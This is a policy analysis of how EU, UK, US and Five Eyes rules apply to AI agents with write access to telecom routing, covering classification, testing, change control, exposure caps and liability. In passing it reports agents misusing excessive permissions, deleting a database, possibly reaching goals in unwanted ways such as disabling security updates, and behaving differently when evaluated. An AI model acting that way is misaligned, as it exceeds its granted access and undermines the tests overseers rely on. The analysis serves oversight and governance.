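In the hypothetical case, an agent with write access to routing misreads an alarm and leaves 300,000 customers unable to make calls. Suppose a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity, so only the first condition is in dispute. The agent's classification is the same in versions A and B of the outage, because the provider classifies the agent before release, based on its purpose rather than on how long a later failure lasts.

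The integrator can argue that its agent runs the network rather than protects it. Keeping traffic moving looks much like the optimisation and ticket handling that the Commission excludes. No equipment broke during the outage, and the routers worked normally once the agent had restored the old configuration. The Commission also treats loss of service differently from physical harm. In its comments on road-traffic analysis, it accepts that such a system may affect whether a service is available, but doesn't regard the system as inherently responsible for harmful outcomes.

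One of the electricity examples also supports the integrator's case. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information service, describes a system that forecasts imbalances in the power grid. A bad forecast could mislead companies that trade electricity and eventually disrupt the supply, but the Commission doesn't count the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. The agent's mistake likewise injured nobody by itself, since someone first had to have an emergency and then fail to get through.

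The argument for high-risk status begins with the second half of Article 3(14), which covers components whose failure endangers people and does not mention physical integrity. Recital 55 also includes components that directly protect either the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The Commission's test combines these alternatives into a single requirement that the component protect people by protecting the infrastructure.

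The danger in the outage is easy to estimate. Suppose that each customer makes an emergency call once every two years on average. A year has 8,760 hours, and customers lost 125,000 hours of service in version A, so the expected number of failed emergency calls is

$$\frac{0.5}{8{,}760} \times 125{,}000 \approx 7$$

In version B it is about 13. Some of these calls would be trivial or accidental, but others would concern fires and heart attacks.

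The Commission accepts a similar chain of events in road traffic. It classifies an intelligent traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, which it calls a direct and immediate risk. A failed emergency call can mean that no ambulance is sent at all. Point 5(d) of Annex III also covers AI systems that evaluate emergency calls or dispatch first responders. Under the draft, an agent that can stop all emergency calls from arriving would not be high-risk, even though software that ranks those calls would be.

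The integrator's best reply is that Annex III applies to systems the provider intends as safety components, and nobody intended this agent to protect callers. But the provider did intend it to control routing for a public phone network, a role in which failure endangers people. Article 6(1b) also does not mention intention.

The text of the amended Act therefore supports classifying a network agent as high-risk, while the Commission's examples support the opposite conclusion. A court might hesitate to accept the textual argument in full, because if any failure that could block an emergency call were enough, an AI billing tool that suspends unpaid phone lines might also be a safety component. Legislators who wanted a more targeted definition can hardly have intended that. A reasonable limit would be to include only AI systems that can cut off emergency calls for many people by their own action.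 Under that test, an agent with write access to shared routing would be high-risk, and a read-only agent would not.

### When a network can't run without its agent

An agent can stop fitting the description in Recital 55 as its operator comes to depend on it. Suppose an operator first installs an agent as an extra check that can block dangerous changes. Engineers can run the network without it, so it fits the recital's description of a component that isn't necessary for the system to function. Over several years the operator gives the agent control of routing and cuts its engineering staff, until the network can't run for a day without the agent. The agent no longer fits the description, although its failure would now be far more dangerous. Cathal Kennedy hopes to run Telenor's network with 20 employees, which would be an extreme case of this dependence.

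The second half of Article 3(14) has the opposite effect, because a failure is more dangerous the more the operator depends on the agent. An integrator could cite the recital to argue that its most important product falls outside the Act, while a regulator could cite the definition to argue that the product's importance brings it within the Act.

The European Commission doesn't apply the recital's phrase consistently. It classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, noting that staff can manage the bridges without it, and compares the system to an emergency button. But it excludes traffic analysis and a predictive-maintenance tool partly for the same reason, that the roads can function without them. It also classifies the traffic-light controller as high-risk, though a busy junction could hardly work normally if nothing controlled its lights.

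A more sensible reading is that the phrase describes typical safety equipment, such as a smoke detector in a server room, and helps distinguish it from the servers. It need not mean that an AI system stops being a safety component once people can't do without it. The final guidelines could easily clarify this.

### What high-risk status would require

An agent classed as high-risk can still be used, but its provider must maintain a risk-management system for as long as it is in use. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For a network agent, the controlled tests suggest that these risks include misleading tickets, out-of-date inventories and several faults occurring at once.

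The provider must also test the agent before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act doesn't set a numerical threshold. By the rule of three, a provider that tolerates one harmful change in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent trials without a harmful change, while a provider that tolerates one in 100 needs only 300. The choice of threshold, which the provider makes initially, therefore matters more than the duty to have one. The Act covers pre-release trials in real-world conditions but not those on a digital copy.

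The other requirements address weaknesses that appeared in the outages and tests:

- **Logs.** The agent must record events automatically. The evidence trace that Bilal and colleagues propose could serve this purpose.
- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the agent's output, override it and stop it. A stop button alone would not have prevented the nine-second database deletion.
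- **Accuracy and robustness.** The agent must perform consistently and withstand errors, faults and attacks, which could include false monitoring data. Under the July law, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity part of this requirement.

The provider would also have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

No outsider has to approve the agent before release. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets these requirements. The European Parliament and Council explain in the July law that, among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently need an outside assessor. An integrator would therefore choose the threshold, run the tests and assess the results itself. National market-surveillance authorities can check its work, but they would need enough technical knowledge to notice that 480 trials came from only 96 templates.

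High-risk status also wouldn't require the operator to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes that duty on some deployers but excludes systems in the critical-infrastructure category (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). The article therefore wouldn't require an operator to work out, before switching on an agent, which customers would suffer most from a failed emergency call.

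### Dates and systems already in use

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

Legislators blamed the delay mainly on missing technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management. An integrator that starts now has to interpret most of the other requirements without a published standard.

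Agents already in use may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a provider releases a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, not just the copies already sold, so an integrator could supply one agent to one operator in November 2027 and continue to sell the same design afterwards without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but systems for private operators have no final deadline.

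How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model should count, since in the tests by Tian and colleagues a different model turned some methods from harmful to helpful. A new permission can matter just as much, because an agent that gains write access to routing becomes far more dangerous, even if the integrator regards the permission as a setting that leaves the design unchanged. If authorities agreed with the integrator, an operator could install a read-only agent before the deadline and expand its powers later without losing the exemption.

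The Commission missed its Article 6(5) deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. In early September the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred to draft guidelines, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted the final ones by 5 December. It also does not seem to have published a summary of the objections it received.

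Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They will still have considerable influence, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission wrote the draft before Article 6(1b) became law, so the final version will have to explain how that article's rule about endangering people fits with the draft's test based on physical integrity. An example of an agent that can change live routing would help operators more than another example about fire alarms.

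The Commission could also settle the matter by adding network agents to Annex III. Article 7 lets it add uses within the existing sectors if their risk is at least equal to that of systems already listed, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether people can avoid depending on it, and how easily its effects can be reversed. Harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible, so a rollback after 25 minutes would not weaken the case for listing an agent that blocks emergency calls. The Commission must also consider whether other EU laws already prevent or substantially reduce the risk, so the case for listing network agents depends partly on how well NIS2 covers them.

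## Resilience duties and testing before deployment

An operator whose agent falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category still has security duties under NIS2, which applies to the company that runs the infrastructure, whatever software it uses. Article 21 requires appropriate and proportionate measures in areas such as business continuity, access control and software maintenance. These measures must address all hazards, including system failures and human error as well as attacks. The duties can therefore cover an agent's mistake even if no intruder was involved.

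Article 21 doesn't explain how to test an agent, though. The more detailed rules differ from one type of company to another.

### Which companies the detailed EU rules cover

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns Article 21 into specific requirements. It applies directly to providers of cloud, data-centre and domain-name services, content delivery networks, trust services and some online platforms. It also covers managed service providers, which run IT systems for other companies, so an integrator that operates an agent for a customer may have duties of its own.

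The regulation's first article lists only some digital infrastructure companies and leaves out operators of public telecom networks, although ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the regulation as setting out requirements for digital infrastructure. Telecom operators follow the national laws that put NIS2 into effect, which can differ between countries and may leave a lot to interpretation. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, worked through NIS2 with a large manufacturer and found that the text doesn't map directly onto security controls.

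The operator in the hypothetical outage runs a public phone network, so the regulation doesn't bind it in that role. The regulation would cover the cloud service through which the operator's agent reaches the language model. It is still the most detailed EU statement of what Article 21 can mean in practice, and a national regulator could borrow from it.

### What a covered company must do before granting write access

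The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, but several of its requirements apply when a company gives one write access.

| Subject | Requirement | Consequence for a network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Update it after significant changes to operations or risks | An accountable manager has to accept the remaining risk |
| Access control | Grant only necessary access and keep a register of it | The agent needs narrow permissions that an inspector can look up |
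| Change control | Document, test and assess changes before making them | The rule covers the agent's installation and its later changes |
| Security testing | Choose tests according to risk and record the results | The company decides what to test and how often |
| Continuity | Test recovery plans and keep backup staff and systems | Engineers must be able to take over from the agent |
| Independent review | Use reviewers outside the line of authority | The company's own staff can do it |

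The regulation doesn't define a "significant change to operations", but letting software alter a live network without individual approval should normally qualify.

The regulation's access rules would have helped in the Kiro case, in which an Amazon agent apparently used an engineer's excessive permissions. The rules cover applications as well as people, require unique identities and restrict shared ones. If an agent works through an engineer's account, its actions appear in the logs as the engineer's. The Kiro outage was in mainland China, where the regulation does not apply, but a cloud provider would find it hard to justify the same arrangement in Europe.

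The rules on security testing are less useful because their examples, which include penetration tests, vulnerability scans and configuration tests, mostly look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. An agent could pass these tests and still wrongly diagnose a fault on a healthy network, as agents did in the tests by Tseng and colleagues. The change-control rule is a better basis for testing an agent's judgement because it requires the company to consider what a change might do, but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials.

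Continuity testing could be demanding if regulators took it seriously. The regulation requires at least partial redundancy of staff with the necessary authority and competence. A company could test this by switching off its agent for a day and giving the remaining engineers a realistic fault to repair. If they couldn't repair it, the agent would have become indispensable, and the company would need more staff or a second way to run the network.

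### Whether each action needs approval

Change procedures must cover software releases, modifications, emergency changes and configuration changes. When an agent raises the routing cost of a link, it changes a configuration, so the rule applies. A company therefore can't approve the agent once and then treat everything it does as ordinary operation.

The regulation requires the company to document each change and, depending on the company's risk assessment, to test it and assess its likely impact before making it. Software could do all of that, and the regulation doesn't require a person to approve each change. ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025), which is advisory, recommends approval before a change goes live but accepts different workflows depending on how critical the system is, how far the change reaches and how urgent it is.

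Requiring a person to approve each action would be impractical for some tasks. T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during one winter storm, and reviewing them at one minute each would have taken 500 hours. IT departments already approve some types of routine, low-risk change in advance, often called standard changes. This works well for scripts because their steps are fixed.

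The advance approval should cover a narrow set of actions rather than the agent as a whole. Permission to "repair routing faults" is far too broad. A better rule would let the agent raise the routing cost on one link at a time, provided that a separate verifier confirms the other path has enough capacity. Software outside the language model would enforce the limit. *Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure*, a blog article on EU rules, adds that the company should also put any change to the agent's permitted actions through change control. Otherwise an engineer could turn a safe, narrow approval into a broad one by editing a settings file.

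### Model updates that the operator doesn't see

A company that runs the language model on its own servers clearly changes software in operation when it installs a new version. It is less clear whether a company does so when a model provider replaces the model behind a cloud service and the company itself changes nothing.

The better reading is that such an update counts as a change to the company's system. Tests by Tian and colleagues showed how much a new model can alter an agent's performance. The regulation also requires companies to analyse the risks from changes in their suppliers' products and services. Its list of terms for supplier contracts includes notice of incidents but not of changes, so a company could have to analyse an update it has not been told about.

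A contract can close this gap by fixing the model version and requiring notice before the provider withdraws it. The company can then replay stored trials on the new version and keep the old one available for rollback. It can also run a fixed set of cases every day to look for unannounced changes. One different answer wouldn't prove much, since agents are inconsistent, but a shift across many cases would justify removing the agent's write access until someone investigates.

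A new runbook, a reworded instruction or a different tool description can also change an agent's behaviour. If every such change required a full set of trials, engineers might avoid correcting outdated runbooks, which would make the agent less safe. A short replay is enough for a small correction, but a new model or a new permission should require the full set.

### Emergency changes

The regulation allows a company to depart from its normal procedures if an emergency makes them impossible to follow. The company must then record the result and explain why it couldn't follow them. An agent that repairs faults is nearly always responding to an alarm, so if every alarm counted as an emergency, the agent would almost never have to follow the normal procedures.

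Emergency changes are still subject to change control, and the exception to the normal procedure applies only if the company could not follow it. An engineer may have no time to write a test plan during an emergency, but an agent can draft a diff and send it to a verifier much faster. An emergency may therefore excuse an agent from waiting for human approval, but it will seldom excuse it from automated checks. ENISA's guidance also recommends applying the normal procedure immediately after the emergency.

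The agent shouldn't decide whether an emergency exists. In the hypothetical outage it misread an alarm, and the same mistake could lead it to skip a check because it wrongly judged that there was no time. An operator could require a person to declare the emergency, or use an independent signal such as a measured loss of traffic. A regulator could also ask what share of an agent's changes used the emergency exception. If it were 40%, the operator would probably be using the exception as a normal procedure.

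### Telecom security rules in the United Kingdom

UK law treats an outage as a security matter even if nobody attacked the network. Under the Communications Act 2003, as amended by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a "security compromise" includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a public network. The hypothetical outage would count as a security compromise in both versions.

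The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 require providers to test their networks and services at appropriate intervals and, as far as possible, to simulate techniques an attacker might use. Like the EU's security tests, these tests could show whether an outsider can hijack an agent through a planted instruction, but they aren't designed to measure how often the agent misreads a genuine alarm.

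A government code of practice gives more detailed advice. Providers don't automatically break the law by departing from it, but Ofcom can ask them to explain why they did. The code recommends raising an alert whenever someone uses an emergency account and auditing the activity afterwards, an approach that would suit agents well.

The 2022 regulations also require network providers to take appropriate measures so that they could, if necessary, keep a UK network running without relying on people, equipment or stored data abroad. An operator whose agent depends on a model hosted in another country would need a way to run the network without that model.

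The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not replace these telecom rules. The regulations it amends cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, according to Westminster Brief. Parliament had almost finished considering the Bill by late November 2026, but ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) does not expect most of its practical effect until around 2028, because ministers still have to write the detailed regulations.

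Those regulations could include tests for agents, but a House of Lords committee found that the Bill did not introduce the security standards the country needs, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. In October the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, which is different from requiring a test before deployment.

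PauseAI UK (2026) had told MPs in January that the Bill also lacked a code of practice for autonomous systems, a duty to be able to shut them down and a duty to have a fallback. It argued that a company with no fallback has a reason to keep a compromised system running, because switching it off would stop the service. The group campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, but this argument doesn't depend on any view about future models and applies equally to an agent that has gradually replaced most of a network's engineers.

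### Federal rules in the United States

No general federal rule appears to require a US telecom operator to test network software before using it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires outage reports, and it requires companies that provide key parts of the 911 system to certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures on backup power, network monitoring and separate circuits. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted an older wiretapping law as requiring carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew that interpretation that November.

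A testing rule might prevent outages like AT&T's in February 2024. A configuration error during a network expansion cut off mobile customers across the country for at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. FCC investigators blamed a lack of peer review and inadequate testing, among other failures. No AI agent was involved, so a rule on testing changes would be useful whether a person or an agent makes them.

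In the United States, mandatory standards for the bulk electricity system already require owners of the most important control systems to test certain configuration changes before making them, except in emergencies. The testing is mostly meant to confirm that a change hasn't weakened security controls, so the standards would need additions to cover an agent's judgement. But they show that regulators can require testing before use without approving each change themselves.

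### The stricter rules for finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter than NIS2 on both technology changes and testing. Financial firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their technology in a controlled way. The detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it, and the firm must plan in advance how to abort or reverse a failed change.

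If a bank let one agent propose, approve and install its own changes, the bank would have trouble showing that the approval was independent. A second agent might not solve the problem if it used the same model and data. A person or a separately built verifier would give the bank a stronger case.

All but the smallest financial companies must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using independent testers, who may be employees. Authorities select some firms for a tougher test, held at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Clearing houses and securities depositories must assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy software that supports critical functions.

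These rules would make operators more disciplined, but copying them wouldn't be enough. A model could change several times between annual tests, and an attack exercise every three years would reveal little about routine diagnosis. The duty to test and independently approve changes is more useful for agents because it applies when the risk changes.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on agents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first guidance from these countries, known as the Five Eyes, specifically on this subject. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the full text, which groups the risks into five categories:

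- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker uses the agent's access.
- Design and configuration risks include checking a permission once at start-up and relying on that answer after it has become outdated.
- Behaviour risks include reaching a goal in an unwanted way. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, through which one error can spread.
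- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and scattered logs hide the cause of an action.

A single approval at deployment could become outdated and fail if the agent or the network changed afterwards, much like the check behind the AWS outage of October 2025.

The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access only as evaluations support it. They want humans to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Until standards and tests improve, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

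The agencies prefer this because they have little confidence in current tests. Small changes in wording can affect the results, the tests may only partly reflect real conditions, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The agencies conclude that such gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is too pessimistic about some tests, since a replay can still show that a new model fails cases the old one passed. But the gaps are a good reason not to remove limits on an agent just because it has passed.

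The advice is also inconsistent about critical infrastructure. It limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out write access to a national network's routing, but then describes how to obtain approval for high-impact actions. An operator could cite the first passage to justify keeping its agent read-only, or the second to justify letting it make supervised changes.

Neither reading is binding. The document makes recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice, and CISA (2026) announced it as guidance. It may still influence what regulators regard as an appropriate precaution, especially in the five countries that signed it. Its influence is likely to be weaker in the EU, since none of the five is a member state.

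### Proposals for a binding test

HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* argues that the US government should replace voluntary guidance with mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure. These would include protection against prompt injection, a human override, logs of autonomous actions and isolation to limit damage. The article says the government can do this under existing authority, which seems optimistic because CISA has little power to impose technical standards on private companies. An agent could also meet all four requirements and still misread alarms, so a performance test would be needed as well.

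#### Permissions in stages

Testing before deployment could become stricter as an agent's authority grows. *Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure* divides actions by their consequences. An agent could restart a single component and report afterwards, but a person would have to approve a change to network access rules. In new situations, or when failures are spreading, the agent would only advise.

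This complements the autonomy scale of Bilal and colleagues. A regulator could require an operator to pass a defined set of trials before moving an agent from drafting changes to making them. The Australian Signals Directorate later gave similar advice on agents for cyber defence, recommending that autonomy increase only as assurance matures (reported in GovTech Review, *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*).

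Deciding which actions are low-risk would be difficult. Restarting one component is usually harmless, but restarting many overloaded servers during the Microsoft outage made many of them freeze again. The same command may need different permissions at different times, so the stages should depend on the state of the network as well as the action.

#### A cap on exposure

An operator can also limit how much an agent may put at risk before a person signs off. If $c_i$ is the number of customers that change $i$ could affect, the agent may continue without approval only while

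$$\sum_{i \in W} c_i \le B$$

where $W$ is a period such as one hour and $B$ is the cap. Adding up the changes matters because an agent could otherwise divide one large change into many small ones.

If the hypothetical operator had set $B$ at 10,000 customers and the cap had held, customers in version A, where the outage lasted 25 minutes, would have lost about 4,200 hours of service instead of 125,000. The expected number of failed emergency calls would have fallen from about seven to 0.24.

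The weakness is estimating $c_i$. The effects of a routing change that looks local can spread, and an agent that chooses a bad change because of a misunderstanding may underestimate its effects for the same reason. The estimate therefore has to come from software outside the agent. Physical or logical barriers between regions are even better, because they limit the damage even if the estimate is wrong.

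#### Independent assessment

Companies that test their own agents can choose easy cases, stop after a good result or overlook problems they don't expect. An independent assessor could keep a set of trials secret and run them on each major version of an agent. This would also make results from different operators easier to compare.

A common set of trials can't reproduce every operator's equipment, staffing and outdated records, so operators would still need to test agents on a copy of their own network. Integrators might also all tune their agents to the same assessor's cases, so the assessor would have to replace those cases regularly. It would be sensible to reserve outside assessment for agents that can affect many customers and let operators test the rest themselves.

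#### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. The technical sandbox in the Five Eyes guidance is instead an isolated environment where an agent can't damage live systems. A telecom regulator could combine the two by watching an agent work on a copy of a network and then allowing it to make a few limited changes on the live one.

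A sandbox would help regulators learn what to ask before they write a permanent rule. It would be less useful for certifying safety, because it may never contain the rare combination of faults that causes a serious outage. Participating companies may also influence the rule in their favour, so regulators should publish failures as well as successes.

Staged permissions and a cap are the best starting point for a binding rule. They don't require agreement on how reliable a model is, and an inspector can check whether they are in force. Independent trials could then determine when an operator may raise the cap.

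### Cost, speed and slower repairs

Testing can be expensive, particularly for small operators that would have to build a realistic copy of their network. The EU regulation already considers a company's size and risk exposure, and allows companies to weigh the cost of a measure against its expected benefit. A fair rule would depend more on what the agent can damage than on the operator's revenue. A small operator with a read-only agent should need few tests, but one that gives an agent control of emergency-call routing shouldn't be exempt just because it is small. Operators could also share tests built from past incidents, after removing confidential details.

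Long tests could also keep operators on older, weaker models or delay urgent security patches, and attackers can exploit a known flaw while the operator is still testing the repair. The EU regulation requires companies to test patches before using them on live systems, but also to apply them within a reasonable time. An operator could get a quick first result on a new model by replaying stored trials, and keep the model read-only while slower tests continue. If it had to install an urgent patch before testing was complete, it could lower the agent's cap until the tests were finished.

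The hardest objection to answer is that approval slows down repairs while customers are without service. A simple comparison shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let $N$ be the number of customers waiting for the repair and $w$ the minutes that approval adds. Let $q$ be the chance that the proposed repair is a harmful change, $r$ the share of harmful changes that the reviewer stops, $M$ the number of customers a harmful change would cut off and $D$ its duration in minutes. Approval reduces the expected loss of service if

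$$q\,r\,M\,D > N\,w$$

Suppose 2,000 customers are waiting for a repair, approval takes ten minutes and the reviewer stops half of all harmful changes. If a harmful change would cut off 300,000 customers for 45 minutes, as in version B of the outage, requiring approval reduces total expected outage time when more than about one in 340 proposed repairs is harmful. By the rule of three, the operator would need roughly 1,000 independent trials with no harmful proposals to show that its agent proposes harmful repairs less often than that.

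With a cap of 10,000 customers, the threshold rises to about one in 11. A few dozen error-free trials could then justify letting the agent act without waiting for approval, because a mistake would do much less damage. A well-enforced cap can therefore speed up repairs, which gives operators who dislike approval steps a reason to support it.

The calculation also depends on the reviewer. If an engineer approves everything, $r$ is zero, and waiting for approval delays the repair without any benefit. In many faults, customers still have service because traffic has already moved to another path, so the repair is less urgent. The operator can then let the agent diagnose the fault immediately and hold the change until an engineer has time to read it properly.

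## Who answers for an agent's actions

Being accountable for an agent's actions can mean owing the regulator compliance, paying for the harm, or being able to explain what happened. In the hypothetical outage, a different company could be accountable in each sense. The regulator would turn to the operator, which gave its agent write access to routing. A caller harmed because no ambulance arrived might have a better claim against the integrator. The model provider might be the only company that knew the model had changed the night before.

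### The operator's duty to the regulator

NIS2 places its security duties on the company that runs the infrastructure and makes the company's top managers answer for them. Under RGPD's text of *Article 20 Governance*, the management body must approve the company's Article 21 measures and oversee their implementation. Its members must undergo training, and each country must ensure that the management body "can be held liable" if the company breaks Article 21. NCSC Ireland, the Irish cybersecurity authority, considers the highest executive level the right place for this accountability.

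Both articles apply whether a person or an agent made a change. If an operator would break the rules by letting a new engineer alter national routing without checks, it also breaks them by letting an untested agent do so. The board can't blame the agent, because the board had to approve the measures meant to control it.

An outage alone doesn't prove a breach, though. Article 21 requires appropriate and proportionate measures, and an operator could have a good verifier, a cap on exposure and a rehearsed rollback and still lose service for 25 minutes. The operator in the hypothetical case would find it harder to show that it had complied, since no engineer approved individual changes and one change could reach 300,000 customers. A regulator would want to know what limits the board had approved instead.

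For essential entities, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other measures fail, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managerial work. DLA Piper (2025) describes these rules as making managers personally accountable, but national law determines much of what that means, so the same decision could expose a director to more risk in one country than in another.

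### When an operator becomes the provider

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator is normally only the deployer, but Article 25 makes it the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
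- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these could easily happen by accident. Suppose an integrator sells a read-only agent for diagnosing faults, and an engineer at the operator connects it to a tool that changes live routing. If write access makes the agent high-risk, the operator takes on a provider's duties for software it didn't build. The integrator would have to give the operator information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out any change that made the agent high-risk. Integrators therefore have a reason to put this exclusion in every contract, and operators should check for it before they give an agent new permissions.

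All of this matters only if the agent is high-risk, and few network agents would be under the Commission's draft guidelines. NIS2 and national telecom law still bind the operators of other agents, but they give a regulator little power over an integrator that only sells software.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and can use a code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the part of the code that requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. This helps a regulator find the right person inside the provider. It is unlikely to help much with a misread alarm at one telecom operator, which is a serious failure but probably not a systemic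 risk under the Act.

### What contracts pay for

Most of the 300,000 customers would have only a contract claim against the operator, and it could be worth very little. Suppose each pays €30 a month and receives a refund for the exact time without service. An average month has 730 hours, so version B of the outage, with 225,000 lost hours, would cost the operator

$$\frac{30}{730} \times 225{,}000 \approx \text{€}9{,}200$$

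in refunds. Version A would cost about €5,100. Some countries and contracts provide for more, especially for business customers, but refunds on this scale give an operator almost no reason to make its agent safer.

The operator may then try to recover its own losses from the integrator, and the integrator from the model provider. Commercial software contracts commonly cap what a supplier has to pay, often at the fees for a certain period. If the loss is $L$ and the cap is $C$, the supplier pays at most

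$$\min(L, C)$$

even if the mistake was entirely its own. Suppose the outage costs the operator €8 million, the integrator's cap is €1 million and the model provider's cap is €100,000. If both claims succeed in full, the operator bears €7 million, the integrator €900,000 and the model provider €100,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because a model provider that charges little for each query will not want to insure a national phone network.

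Suppliers can also leave the whole loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan does this with losses its AI agent causes. An operator with a large budget may be able to negotiate better terms, while a small one may have to accept the standard contract.

### Negligence without a negligent employee

People who have no contract with the operator, or whose contract provides too little compensation, may sue for negligence. They generally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. National laws often restrict compensation for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property. English and German courts seldom award such compensation in negligence cases, while French law is more open to it. A shop that couldn't take card payments during an outage might therefore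 have a claim in one country but not in another.

Replacing an engineer with an agent can make these cases harder to win. In many legal systems an employer is liable for its staff's careless mistakes, so a claimant only needs to show that the engineer was careless. An agent isn't an employee and can't be negligent in law, so the claimant has to find carelessness in an earlier human decision, such as granting write access, skipping tests or setting no cap. That might be possible in the hypothetical case, because the Five Eyes guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions. But an operator that tested its agent well could argue that it took reasonable care, even if an engineer who made the same mistake would have been negligent.

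### The new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were careful. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. According to Baird (2026), three member states had finished writing the directive into national law by September, and twelve more had draft legislation.

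Agents released earlier remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. Replacing an agent's language model could have that effect if it increased the risk and changed the agent's performance in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen.

Software counts as a product however a company supplies it, including through the cloud. The integrator is the agent's manufacturer, and the model provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either.

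An operator that only buys and runs an agent isn't a manufacturer, so these rules don't apply to it, even though it granted the agent write access. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds the agent for its own use or substantially modifies it without the integrator's consent. A contract clause on permitted changes can therefore determine whom an injured caller may sue.

Even then, only a few victims of the outage could use the directive. In the table, we assume that they can prove the agent was defective and caused the harm.

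| Loss in the outage | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heart attack does lasting damage because the ambulance comes late | Yes | Personal injury, including the lost income that follows |
| A fire spreads through a home because nobody can call for help | Yes | Damage to private property |
| A fire destroys equipment used only in a factory | No | The property is exclusively professional |
| A shop loses a day's card payments | No | Pure economic loss |
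| The operator pays for refunds and overtime | No | Only natural persons can suffer damage under the directive |

The directive covers property used both at home and for work, but it does not cover damaged data if the owner uses that data for work at all. About seven emergency calls are expected to fail in version A and 13 in version B, so the directive would help at most a handful of people out of 300,000.

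Those people would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. This would weaken an integrator's argument that no software is perfect and that one misread alarm doesn't make a product defective. A line in the manual that the agent "may make mistakes" would also be a poor defence.

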